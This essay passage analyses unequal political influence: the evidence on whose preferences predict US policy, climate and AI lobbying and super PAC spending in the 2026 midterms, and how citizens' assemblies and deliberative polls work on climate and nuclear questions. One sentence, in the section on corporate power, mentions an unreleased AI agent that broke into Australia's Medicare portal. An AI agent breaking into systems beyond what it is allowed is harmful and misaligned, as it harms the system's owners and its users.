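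The right to speak is also worth little if officials are listening to someone else in private. Robert Brulle, a sociologist who studies climate politics, complains in *Money talks when trying to influence climate change legislation* (2018) that lobbyists' claims face "no open debate or refutation" when they meet officials. Ignoring someone does more harm in deliberation than in a vote count, where it changes the total by only one, because that person may have a reason that would correct everybody else's mistake. For example, the people of a coastal town may know that the official flood map is wrong but be unable to afford an engineer to prove it. Some actors can also skip the discussion altogether. A company that wants to train a risky AI system needs nobody's agreement unless a law requires it.

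### Whose preferences predict American policy

The best-known evidence on whose views influence policy comes from the political scientist Martin Gilens, who collected survey questions that pollsters asked Americans between 1981 and 2002 about 1,779 proposed policy changes. For each change, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Gilens and Benjamin Page added the positions of 43 interest groups. They used a statistical model to estimate how much the support of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each mattered when the support of the others stayed the same. On their own, average citizens' views predicted policy fairly well. Once the model included the affluent and the interest groups, the estimate for average citizens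 fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the estimate for the affluent was 0.76.

Critics soon pointed out that the middle class and the affluent mostly want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien reanalysed the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. They disagreed on only 185, and the affluent got their way on 98 of those (53%), a share close enough to half that it could be due to chance. But the government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26% of those that only the middle class favoured. According to a summary by the Institute for Free Speech, an advocacy group that opposes limits on campaign money, Omar Bashir also found that the two groups won about equally often, and that the 2014 model tends to underestimate the middle class's influence.

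In *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, Enns (2026) criticises another of Gilens's tests, which used only policies where support in two income groups differed by more than ten points. Four invented policies show what can go wrong.

| Policy | Poor in favour | Affluent in favour | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 80% | 40% |
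| C | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 80% | 50% | 30% |

Two explanations fit every row of the table exactly. One is that the poor have no influence. The chance of adoption rises steadily with support among the affluent but not with support among the poor, since it is 30% for A, for D, and on average for B and C. The other is that both groups count equally, and something else, such as business lobbying, adds ten points to whatever the affluent like more. The affluent like both A and B more than the poor do, and between those two policies the chance rises as more of the poor approve. The same happens between C and D.

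When Enns allowed for such a bonus in the real data, the estimated influence of the poorest group rose from almost nothing to about the same as that of the affluent. His simulations give much the same result when policy follows only one group, so he concludes only that these data can't separate the two groups' influence. The data also don't measure the influence of billionaires, since the "affluent" family in the study earned just over $155,000 in 2022 terms, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn together.

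In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens answered an earlier criticism from Enns by arguing that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too are lucky rather than influential. The distinction matters because they can count on getting what they want only while richer people agree with them. The statistician Andrew Gelman adds in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”* (2026) that having more than zero influence is still far from having an equal share. The data also leave out any proposal that pollsters never asked about, including those that donors kept off the agenda. In Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas writes that majority opinion has no correlation with American policy after controlling for the preferences of the richest tenth. Enns's work is a good reason to drop that claim, but not a good reason to believe that influence is equal.

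### Lobbying on climate bills

Brulle (2018), in *The climate lobby*, searched US federal lobbying reports for terms such as "global warming" and "cap and trade", and estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying Congress on climate change between 2000 and 2016. Spending stayed below $50 million a year until 2006 and reached $362 million in 2009, when a major climate bill had a real chance of passing. Between 2006 and 2016, electric utilities spent $554 million, fossil fuel companies $370 million and the transport sector $252 million. The Independent reports that environmental groups and renewable energy companies together spent about a tenth as much as the high-emitting sectors.

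These totals don't show who lobbied for which side. Some utilities that burned natural gas supported the 2009 bill because it would have hurt their coal-burning rivals more. The totals also leave out spending on advertising and think tanks, so they understate the money spent on persuasion, including industry's efforts to create doubt about the science.

The Waxman-Markey bill would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. It passed the House of Representatives in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. Companies spent over $700 million lobbying on it, according to emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy*. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) combined the lobbying records with estimates of how the bill would change the value of each listed company. According to the abstract published by EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, they calculated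 that lobbying cut the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points, at an expected cost to society of $60 billion. Companies that expected to lose money from it lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

The 13 points come from a theoretical model, so they are a rough guide. Even if they are exact, lobbying was only one of several causes. Senator Edward Kennedy's death left the Democrats without the 60th vote they needed to end debate, and President Obama put health care first.

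### AI money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies have taken up lobbying quickly. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on it in 2024, nearly seven times as much as in 2023. Far more money went into the November 2026 congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, American groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Two networks dominated spending by AI interest groups in the 2026 election. Leading the Future wants light federal rules to replace state laws, and its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stricter oversight. The fundraising totals below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). The spending figures and election results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After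 $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed for Congress | 48 | 17 |
| Winners | 41, with two races still undecided | 10 |

Leading the Future's candidates won more often, but it backed many people in safe seats, so their wins are weak evidence of what its money did. The national swing to the Democrats makes the results even harder to interpret. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a super PAC close to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina. She might have lost regardless of her or her donors' views on AI, since Republicans were losing safe seats elsewhere too.

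The race that drew most attention was a Democratic primary in New York City. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future made him its first target. At first this seemed to help him. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, called the attack "a nice boost" for a candidate who had been far from the lead. He lost in June, after the network had spent $8 million against him and Public First had spent $15 million for him. Because the side with more money lost, his defeat doesn't prove that AI money can end a career, though commentators often treat it as proof. Nobody knows how the primary would have gone without the money.

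Helping a candidate win doesn't guarantee his loyalty, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Public First has more solid results. The winners it backed include Scott Wiener, who wrote California's vetoed bill on catastrophic harms, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law. Both can now put proposals before Congress, though Public First can't show that they would have lost without its support.

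The most important effect of the money might be to deter senators from introducing bills, which election results would not show. *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, from the Daily Caller News Foundation, reports that an activist who campaigns against the industry told WIRED the money was meant to scare legislators away from AI safety. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a network that wants no new law can succeed with the support of a minority of senators.

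The money did little for deliberation. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reports that one of Leading the Future's first advertisements praised a Texas candidate as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI, so it gave viewers no argument about AI to weigh. Both networks also rely largely on technology money and favour developing AI. Americans who told pollsters that they wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems had no network of comparable size.

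### Power that companies hold without asking

Elections matter less if elected governments don't make the important decisions. In Engelsberg Ideas, Tasioulas argues that digital technology has moved governing power from states to companies in two ways. Companies now do work that belongs to government, such as running digital infrastructure and helping to police borders. They also set rules for others, as when a software firm designs the risk score that a judge consults before granting bail. He adds that they often do this secretly and with little regard for human rights.

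OpenAI trained and released GPT-4 without needing approval from any American official. The company finished training the model in August 2022, chose the outsiders who would test it, decided which risks were acceptable, and released it in March 2023. Even OpenAI's own board had less control than it had on paper. When it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

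Three years later, American federal law had barely changed, apart from voluntary agreements. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that Congress had passed no AI law by the end of October. She also describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters for a communications firm. In it, 58% opposed companies building AI that is smarter than humans at nearly everything, but companies can still do so.

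Tasioulas is therefore right about who decides, at least in the United States. It is less clear that the power moved away from governments, since none had been licensing AI models and then stopped. Governments can also claim this power. China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public, and the European Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous general-purpose model. Training is harder to govern than release. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal had not been released, so a rule about releases would not have covered it.

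Training AI models requires huge data centres, which gives local voters some control. NDTV Profit reports that 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres in 2026. But a company that loses a vote in one town can build in another, much as Cohen's mobile investor can walk away from a discussion of labour standards.

Tasioulas would make the companies themselves more democratic. He would replace Meta's Oversight Board, some two dozen experts who review the company's decisions about posts, with a much wider group of the people affected. This could work well for rules about speech, which users understand from experience. It would work less well for decisions about releasing a frontier model, because many of the people at risk have never used the company's products. Any such body's decisions would also need to be legally binding, or the company could ignore them when the stakes were highest.

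### Whether companies are as powerful as they look

There is a good case that money doesn't make voices unequal. In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues (2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found that the side with more money often failed to get what it wanted, partly because there were rich organisations on both sides. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, changes almost nobody's choice of candidate in an American general election.

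Public hostility limits companies too. By election day, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Miller and colleagues report that Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats then won almost every statewide race. Brockman dropped a second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after his employees objected. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites The Intercept's finding that the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries and then largely withdrew, putting only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

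This shows that money can't easily buy an unpopular result in public view, but it is weaker evidence about a clause in a spending bill or a low-turnout primary. Baumgartner and colleagues also found that the status quo usually survives, which benefits an industry that already faces few rules. The hostility may not last, and in 2026 much of it was about data centres and electricity bills rather than catastrophic risk.

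Another defence of AI companies is that their power comes from knowing more, and that expertise need not mean domination. The philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines domination as the ability to interfere in someone's life without having to answer to them. A slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can stop being kind whenever he likes. A surgeon doesn't dominate her patients, because she needs their consent and can lose her licence. By this definition, even a careful AI company dominates the public if the public could not stop it from being careless. This applies Dahl's distinction between delegating power and giving it away to firms, and it suggests that the remedy is to give the public control over the experts, not to reduce their number.

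### Remedies

Some evidence supports limits on campaign money. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down bans on independent election spending by companies and unions. Tilman Klumpp and colleagues (2016) estimated that in states that lost such bans, Republicans' chances of winning seats in the lower house rose by about four percentage points. Eric Avis and colleagues (2022) found that stricter spending limits in Brazil's mayoral elections attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to win again. This suggests that limits don't protect incumbents, as people sometimes object, even though incumbents are already well known. In the United States, though, the Court treats political spending as protected speech, so limits on super PACs would need a new ruling or a constitutional amendment.

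Public funding of small donations faces fewer legal obstacles. New York City matches small donations eight to one, so a gift of $50 can become $450. In 2009, when the match was six to one, small donors to city council candidates lived in almost 90% of the city's census block groups, while small donors to state assembly candidates, who got no match, lived in about 30%. Seattle gives each resident four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen (2022) estimated that the vouchers more than quadrupled the number of donors and raised the number of candidates by 86%. Neither programme limits spending by outside groups. Amazon put about $1.5 million into Seattle's council elections in 2019, although most of the candidates it favoured lost.

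Poorer groups also need money between elections to hire their own experts. In the 1970s, the Canadian judge Thomas Berger led an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley. He arranged public funding for Indigenous and environmental groups, which used it to commission research and question the companies' witnesses. In 1977 he recommended a ten-year delay, and regulators rejected the leading proposal that year. This is only one case, and Berger might have reached the same view anyway, but the groups could hardly have challenged the companies' engineers without the funding. An AI inquiry could pay for independent testing in the same way.

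The evidence that journalism matters is stronger than the evidence that subsidies work. James Snyder and David Strömberg (2010) compared congressional districts that line up with a newspaper's market to districts that cut across several markets. In the badly matched districts, papers covered the local representative less, voters knew less about him, and he did less for the district. James Curran and colleagues (2009) found that the knowledge gap between rich and poor was smaller in countries with strong public broadcasters, though those countries differ in many other ways. Public funding also gives politicians a way to punish reporters. In 2025 Congress cancelled $1.1 billion it had already promised to American public broadcasting. Public funding should therefore run for many years and pass through an independent body.

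Finally, governments can pay people to take part. Athens began paying citizens to attend the Assembly around 400 BC, so that labourers could afford a day away from work. San Francisco now pays low-income jurors $100 a day, and more than 80% of those in its pilot scheme said they could not have served without the payment. Paying 100 citizens the same rate to study AI policy for 20 days would cost $200,000, one-fortieth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

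## What citizens conclude when they study climate change and nuclear policy

If 100 citizens were paid to study AI policy for 20 days, they might still be unrepresentative of the country or hear only one side. Organisers of citizen panels, known as mini-publics, have often faced both problems, mostly on climate change and occasionally on nuclear power. Two designs are common. In a citizens' assembly, members meet over several sessions, hear evidence and write recommendations. In a Deliberative Poll, which the Stanford political scientist James Fishkin devised, members answer the same questionnaire before and after discussion, so that researchers can measure how their opinions change.

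### How a mini-public works

Climate Assembly UK, which met in 2020, is a useful example because its organisers published so much about it. Six House of Commons committees asked the assembly how the country should meet its legal target of net zero by 2050, which means removing as much greenhouse gas from the atmosphere as it emits.

Climate Assembly UK's organisers posted 30,000 letters to randomly selected households, according to Involve, the charity that ran the assembly. *The path to net zero*, the assembly's report, states that a fifth of the addresses were in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Only 1,748 people (5.8%) accepted. A computer then chose 110 of them by lot (sortition), within limits that made the group resemble the population in age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural home, and concern about climate change. Of these, 108 came to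 the first weekend in Birmingham. They received £150 per weekend, and the organisers paid for travel, hotels and, where necessary, childcare.

Four experts drafted the programme and suggested speakers. An advisory panel with members from Greenpeace, the Confederation of British Industry and the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, commented on every part of it. Parliamentary staff approved the result. The assembly heard 47 speakers. Some had to cover the range of views on a topic, while others argued for their own, and assembly members knew beforehand which kind each speaker was.

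After questioning the speakers, members talked at small tables, each with a professional facilitator who made sure that everyone could speak. The organisers changed the seating plan every day. There was too much material for everyone to study, so the assembly split into three groups, one for travel, one for home heating and energy, and one for food, land and shopping. All the members studied electricity and how to remove greenhouse gases from the air.

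Members wrote and voted on some proposals themselves. On other questions, they voted on options that the experts had prepared. Using prepared options helped the assembly cover more topics and produce a set of policies that could together reach net zero, but it also gave the experts a good deal of influence over what members could choose.

### Why organisers do not simply draw 100 names

A simple random draw of 100 people often misses small groups. If a group makes up 2% of the population, the chance that the draw includes none of its members is 0.98^100, or about 13%. In a country with ten such groups, the chance of missing at least one is roughly three in four. Northern Ireland, with 2.8% of the UK's population, would be missing from about one draw in seventeen.

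Stratified selection sets limits, before the draw, on how many places each group gets. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 100-member panel for Wisconsin with 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, and separate limits for education and other traits. A computer looks for panels that meet all the limits at once and chooses among them at random. The limits usually apply to one trait at a time, so a panel could have the right number of young people and the right number of graduates but no young graduates.

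Stratifying also can't correct for a trait that nobody recorded. Suppose half the population trusts Parliament, and 8% of those people accept an invitation, compared with 4% of everyone else. If the organisers write to 30,000 people, 1,200 who trust Parliament and 600 who don't will accept. About two-thirds of a panel drawn from these volunteers will trust Parliament, even if the panel matches the country perfectly on age and region. These numbers are invented, but the overall acceptance rate of 6% is close to the real one.

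To guard against the most obvious bias, Climate Assembly UK asked people how concerned they were about climate change. Its members included 19 who were not very or not at all concerned, slightly more than their share of the population, though only three were not concerned at all. It set no limits for trust in politicians or interest in politics, either of which could affect both who accepts an invitation and what members recommend.

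People who accept an invitation to a citizens' assembly may still drop out. In 25 assemblies in Canada and the United States, Assos and colleagues found higher dropout rates among young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without permanent housing and those with the least education. They suggest that people with little money have more trouble overcoming an illness or a last-minute shift at work. Organisers usually keep substitutes ready, and Assos and colleagues show that an algorithm can choose better ones than current methods do by predicting who will drop out.

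*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good stratified sample is likely to represent the public better than the voters in a low-turnout election. That seems right, and a public hearing, which anyone with a free evening can attend, probably represents the public less well than either. But when 94% of the people invited don't accept, an assembly's vote is better evidence of what willing citizens think after study than of what the whole country would think after the same study.

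### What Climate Assembly UK recommended

The members wanted to keep flying and driving but make both cleaner. They recommended ending sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030 to 2035, and cutting car use by only 2% to 5% per decade. They accepted some growth in air travel but rejected a 65% rise in passenger numbers by 2050. Of those who studied travel, 80% supported taxes that increase as people fly more often and further, which they thought fairer than the alternatives. Members also wanted people to voluntarily eat 20% to 40% less meat and dairy.

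The table shows some of the votes that Climate Assembly UK published. The remaining members were unsure or did not vote.

| Proposal | In favour | Against | Who voted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forests and better forest management | 99% | 0% | Whole assembly |
| Offshore wind | 95% | 0% | Whole assembly |
| Onshore wind | 78% | 9% | Whole assembly |
| Advertising bans and restrictions | 74% | 18% | One group |
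| Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air | 42% | 39% | Whole assembly |
| Nuclear power | 34% | 46% | Whole assembly |
| Personal carbon allowances | 25% | 57% | One group |
| Changes to income tax or working hours | 17% | 75% | One group |

Members did not simply endorse every green idea put to them. They also declined to pass two proposals for reaching net zero before 2050.

Some of the percentages are imprecise because few people voted. Each of the three groups had only about 36 members, so the 80% vote for taxes on frequent flyers came from fewer than 30 people. In the whole assembly, the gap between supporters and opponents of nuclear power was 12 points, but chance alone could shift it by about 17 points in either direction, so another assembly chosen in the same way might have been evenly split. The votes on wind and forests were far too lopsided to be due to chance.

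The recommendations may also be inconsistent about removing greenhouse gases, though the assembly had asked for them to be read as a consistent whole. Its choices on flying and farming would leave 45 to 55 million tonnes a year for the country to remove in 2050. Members preferred to do this with trees, peatlands and wooden buildings, and fewer than half supported the two engineered methods on offer. In 2019 the government's advisers, the Committee on Climate Change, had assumed that engineered methods would do much of the removal. Elected governments, too, often promise more than their policies can deliver.

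### Climate assemblies and government plans

*Citizens call for sufficiency and regulation* (Lage, Thema et al., 2023) compares eleven climate assemblies, ten national and one run by the European Union. It counts how many of their recommendations involved "sufficiency", the paper's term for consuming and producing less overall by changing how people live. The term covers policies that lead people to drive less, for example, but not those that make cars more efficient. Of 860 recommendations for cutting emissions, 332 (39%) involved sufficiency, three to six times the share in the official energy and climate plans of the EU countries that had held assemblies. The assemblies were also more willing to use regulation. Sufficiency policies won 93% approval on average.

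Lage and colleagues conclude that governments avoid sufficiency policies because of their own reluctance and competing interests, not because the policies lack legitimacy. The counts support this in part, since citizens who study climate change do seem willing to accept rules that politicians consider too risky. But the comparison weights every recommendation equally, so a ban on advertising for polluting products counts as much as a policy that saves a hundred times as much carbon. It also includes policies that only partly concern sufficiency, such as faster railways, which many people would welcome even if they didn't care about the climate.

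The 93% figure needs particular caution because it covers only recommendations that made it into the final documents. In the EU panel, that required at least 70% support, and the assemblies in Austria and Luxembourg worked by consensus. Ideas that members reject are usually left out of the document, so they don't lower the average. The French climate convention voted down a 28-hour working week, so its members, like those in Britain, rejected a direct way of producing and consuming less.

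Ministers also have to fund their policies and expect to answer to people who never heard the evidence, whereas an assembly can recommend cheaper train travel without having to find the money. An assembly's conclusions are therefore good evidence of what informed citizens would accept in principle, but weaker evidence that the public would tolerate a policy once they had to pay for it.

### America in One Room

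The best measurements of how deliberation changes opinions on climate change come from an online Deliberative Poll in September 2021. The Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *America in One Room* project recruited 962 Americans through NORC. They read a briefing with arguments for and against each policy, discussed the policies by video in 104 small groups, and questioned experts who disagreed with each other. Software moderated the discussions, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and prompting quiet members to speak.

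Another 661 people answered the questionnaires at about the same times but did not deliberate. Without this control group, nobody could tell whether the discussions or a summer of wildfires and floods had changed people's minds. Fishkin and his colleague Larry Diamond report in Persuasion's *Is the Climate Crisis Just Too Hot for Us to Handle?* that the control group "barely budged". The figures below for the deliberators come from that article and from Bürgerrat's *America in One Room* (2021).

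| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agree that humans are causing climate change, all participants | 66% | 77% |
| Agree that humans are causing it, Republicans | 35% | 54% |
| Support reaching net zero in the United States by 2050 | 54% | 66% |
| Support serious action against climate change | 63% | 78% |
| Correct answers to factual questions | 62% | 78% |

Opinion changed significantly on 66 of the 72 policy questions, almost always toward doing more about climate change. On the 27 questions that had divided the parties most sharply, opinion changed significantly on 22 compared with the control group. Democrats changed their views too, becoming more willing to include a new generation of nuclear power plants. Most Republicans remained wary of a 2050 deadline for phasing out oil and natural gas.

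These results are surprising because Dan Kahan found that Americans who know more science disagree more about climate change. In the Deliberative Poll, participants learned more and the parties moved closer together. Both findings can be true if, as Druckman and McGrath suggest, people are divided partly by which sources they trust, since everyone in the poll read the same briefing and had to listen to people who disagreed with them.

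The control group was imperfect because NORC drew it as a separate sample instead of randomly selecting it from people who had agreed to deliberate. People who volunteer for hours of discussion may be more open to changing their minds than people who only agree to fill in a survey. Weighting the two groups to match on age or education would not remove that difference. The effect on a typical American could therefore be smaller than the table suggests, though the difference is unlikely to account for a 19-point shift among Republicans.

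### Whether organisers decide the answer

Nearly all the movement in 2021 was toward climate action, so a sceptic could suspect that the organisers had designed the event to produce that result. The welcome letter in the briefing book, Stanford Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Climate and Energy* (2021), told participants that they would discuss "the choices America faces for confronting our climate problems", which assumes there is a problem to confront. Climate Assembly UK made the same assumption when it asked its members how to reach net zero rather than whether to. Two charitable foundations, one of which exists to promote climate action, provided about £440,000 of the British assembly's £560,000 in funding, though neither had a say in how the assembly ran.

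It can be fair to start from an assumption. Parliament had already passed the British target into law, and human-caused warming is as well established as almost anything in science. A briefing that gave equal space to people who deny it would have repeated the mistake Elizabeth Anderson attributes to the news media. The risk of unfairness is greater on questions of value and cost, where a briefing can leave out a respectable option without saying anything false. Members can't easily notice such an omission, which limits what we can learn from the survey of Climate Assembly UK's members, in which 78% found the information fair and balanced and 6% did not.

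Some evidence counts against the suspicion that Deliberative Polls only push people to the left. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) reports that participants in an earlier America in One Room, held in Dallas in 2019, moved left on immigration, health care, the environment and foreign policy but right on the economy. A better test would be to have two teams with opposing politics run separate panels on the same question and see whether the panels agreed.

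Some supporters of sortition criticise citizens' panels more harshly than its opponents do. A post on the blog Equality by Lot, *A three-weekend event convenes 150 allotted EU citizens in Brussels for discussing* (2024), attacks an EU panel on energy efficiency as public relations that gives jobs and status to a political and academic elite. It calls the idea that 150 people could produce independent ideas about energy in three weekends "transparently absurd". Three weekends are too short to invent an energy policy, but they may be enough to decide whether frequent flyers should pay more, if the experts have set out the options honestly. The shorter the event, the more its result depends on whoever wrote the options. Longer meetings would help, as would a rule letting members call their own witnesses and add options.

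### Group polarisation

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, argues in *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002) that discussion often makes people more extreme, moving groups further in the direction most of their members already favoured. If five of six people oppose a treaty, most of the arguments they exchange will be against it, and each person will leave knowing more arguments against it. People also become more confident when others agree with them, and some adjust their views to stay in good standing with the group.

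David Schkade, Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested this in Colorado with about 60 people and published the results as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). They formed small groups of liberals in Boulder and conservatives in Colorado Springs, which discussed, among other topics, whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming. On a ten-point scale, average support fell from about 5 to about 3 among the conservatives and rose slightly among the liberals, who were already above 9. After about fifteen minutes of discussion, the views of the two cities differed more, and the views within each group differed less.

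The Colorado result is a serious warning about discussion among like-minded people, but the groups there had almost none of the features of a mini-public. They were politically uniform and had no balanced briefing, expert witnesses or facilitator. In Dallas, where each group of about 13 people was politically mixed, the average positions of Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 20 of the 26 most divisive proposals.

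Besides mixing people who disagree, a facilitator and rules for discussion may also help. Kim Strandberg, Staffan Himmelroos and Kimmo Grönlund (2019) put like-minded Finns into groups to discuss the status of the Swedish language. Opinions became more extreme in groups that talked freely, but not in groups that had a facilitator and rules. Good rules may therefore keep opinions from becoming more extreme in an assembly where nearly everyone agrees, such as one in a coal town or a city full of software engineers, although it would still lack the other side's arguments.

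Moving closer together isn't always an improvement. If Republicans and Democrats both adopted the same mistaken belief, measured polarisation would fall. Averages can also miss changes in individual opinion. If four people rate a policy 2, 4, 6 and 8 before a discussion, and 8, 6, 4 and 2 respectively after it, everyone has changed their mind, but the average and the spread are the same. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that real deliberation produces complicated rearrangements of this kind, which standard measures may miss. It links these changes to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, and finds that the link depends on how researchers define a good argument.

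In an interview with Moscrop (2025), *Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive — It's Empirical*, Fishkin presents his method of deliberation as a way to reduce polarisation, misinformation and political cynicism. The evidence supports his claim about polarisation during the deliberations, but there is much less evidence about what happens after participants go home.

### Whether the changes last

Fishkin and colleagues surveyed the Dallas participants again ten months later, in July 2020, during a bitter presidential campaign. Most of the changes in their policy views had reversed. Some differences from their original positions remained, but these seem to disappear when the participants are compared with the control group. When asked whether participants in the 2021 climate poll would return to their old opinions, the organisers said in Stanford's *America in One Room Climate and Energy* that they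 do "to some degree".

Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for the main purpose of a mini-public, which is to find out what people think while the evidence is fresh. We accept a jury's verdict even if the jurors have forgotten most of the testimony a year later. The comparison works well for a decision that a government makes once, such as whether to finish a power station, but less well for a climate policy that has to last through eight or ten elections, since even the people who recommended it may stop supporting it.

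They also found an effect that did last. Shortly before the 2020 election, the control group preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 3.8 points, while the people who had deliberated preferred him by 28.2 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to the weekend in Dallas making participants more politically engaged. The full size of the effect is hard to accept, because about 12 of every 100 voters would have to switch from Trump to Biden to widen the gap that much, at a time when most of the changes in their policy views had faded. The people who agreed to fly to Dallas may have differed from the control group in ways the surveys missed, which could explain part of the gap.

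The 2021 poll offers more modest evidence. A year later, participants who considered climate change important to their vote were more likely to want Democrats to control Congress. In the control group, the importance people gave climate change was hardly related to which party they preferred. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* found no such difference between the groups for crime, which nobody had discussed in the poll. Deliberation may therefore do more to make people vote on their existing opinions than to change those opinions. However, the result depends on comparing two separate samples, and it concerns which party people preferred, not whether they chose better.

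### South Korea's unfinished reactors

In June 2017 South Korea's new president, Moon Jae-in, suspended work on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6. He had promised to move the country away from nuclear power. The reactors were almost 30% complete and had already cost about 1.6 trillion won (roughly $1.4 billion). Moon asked a public deliberation committee, led by a former Supreme Court judge, to let citizens study whether to finish them.

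The committee surveyed 20,006 people by telephone, and nearly 6,000 were willing to take part. It drew 500 of them, balancing the group by age, sex and opinion on the reactors. Members studied a briefing book that campaigners on both sides had contributed to, and watched lectures online. In October, 471 members completed a final three-day meeting with experts and small-group discussions. The committee surveyed the members at each stage.

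| | First survey | Start of the final meeting | End of the final meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the reactors | 36.6% | 44.7% | 57.2% |
| Stop building them | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39.4% |
| Undecided | 35.8% | 24.6% | 3.3% |

When the committee asked members to choose one side, 59.5% voted to finish the reactors, and the government did so. Both sides had gained support as undecided members made up their minds, but the side for finishing gained nearly twice as much. Support for finishing roughly tripled among people in their twenties. There was no control group, but national polls stayed fairly even during the same weeks, so news coverage alone is unlikely to explain the change.

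Members also answered a broader question, and 53% wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power in future, compared with about 10% who wanted it to rely more. The two answers are compatible, because someone can think that a country should build fewer reactors and still see no point in abandoning two that have already cost so much. Voters could not have expressed that view in a yes-or-no referendum on nuclear power.

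Citizens who study nuclear power do not seem to converge on a single answer. The South Koreans chose to finish two reactors, American Democrats became more favourable to new ones, and more members of Climate Assembly UK opposed nuclear power than supported it. The three groups considered different questions and had different alternatives. Britain has plenty of wind, while South Korea imports nearly all its fuel. Dread of nuclear power may not be simply a mistake that information removes, since we might then have expected all three groups to end up in favour. British members worried about cost and waste as well as safety, and they still did after several hours of expert evidence.

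### Briefed surveys on nuclear weapons

Good judgement about the Shin-Gori reactors is only weak evidence of good judgement about nuclear weapons. A panel deciding about a power station can examine published costs and decades of safety records, whereas one deciding about nuclear strategy would have to guess how a foreign leader would react in a crisis, often without access to the relevant secrets.

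The closest evidence on weapons comes from surveys by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. Respondents read a short explanation of a policy, rate arguments for and against it, and then make a recommendation. Experts on different sides review the text beforehand. In early 2019 the programme surveyed more than 2,000 registered voters this way on nuclear weapons. About eight in ten wanted to extend New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons until it expired in February 2026. Roughly two-thirds favoured requiring the president to get approval from Congress before using nuclear weapons first. About six in ten, including a majority of Republicans, favoured phasing out land-based long-range missiles.

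The voters in the Maryland survey sound more cautious than the Americans who, in Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino's experiment, were willing to bomb an Iranian city. The two results are compatible because the Maryland survey asked about rules and arsenals in peacetime. A person could sincerely want any first strike to require approval from Congress, and still want Congress to grant it during a war.

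Respondents in the Maryland surveys read alone, so nobody challenged their reasons or raised considerations that the briefing had missed. How much this matters depends on how much discussion contributes to a mini-public's results. In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer (2003) studied a citizens' jury on a road through an Australian rainforest and found that opinions changed more while jurors were absorbing information than during the formal discussion later. The jury had only a dozen members, but the finding hints that a briefed survey captures some of the benefit of a mini-public at a small fraction of the cost. The Maryland survey also didn't ask for people's opinions before the briefing, so it can't show how much the briefing changed them.

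Evidence on proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, is thinner still. In August 2015 the Maryland programme briefed about 700 registered voters on the agreement to limit Iran's nuclear programme and the main criticisms of it. About 55% recommended that Congress approve the agreement, and Democrats were far more favourable than Republicans. The short briefing did not remove the partisan divide, and participants had no discussion that might have narrowed it.

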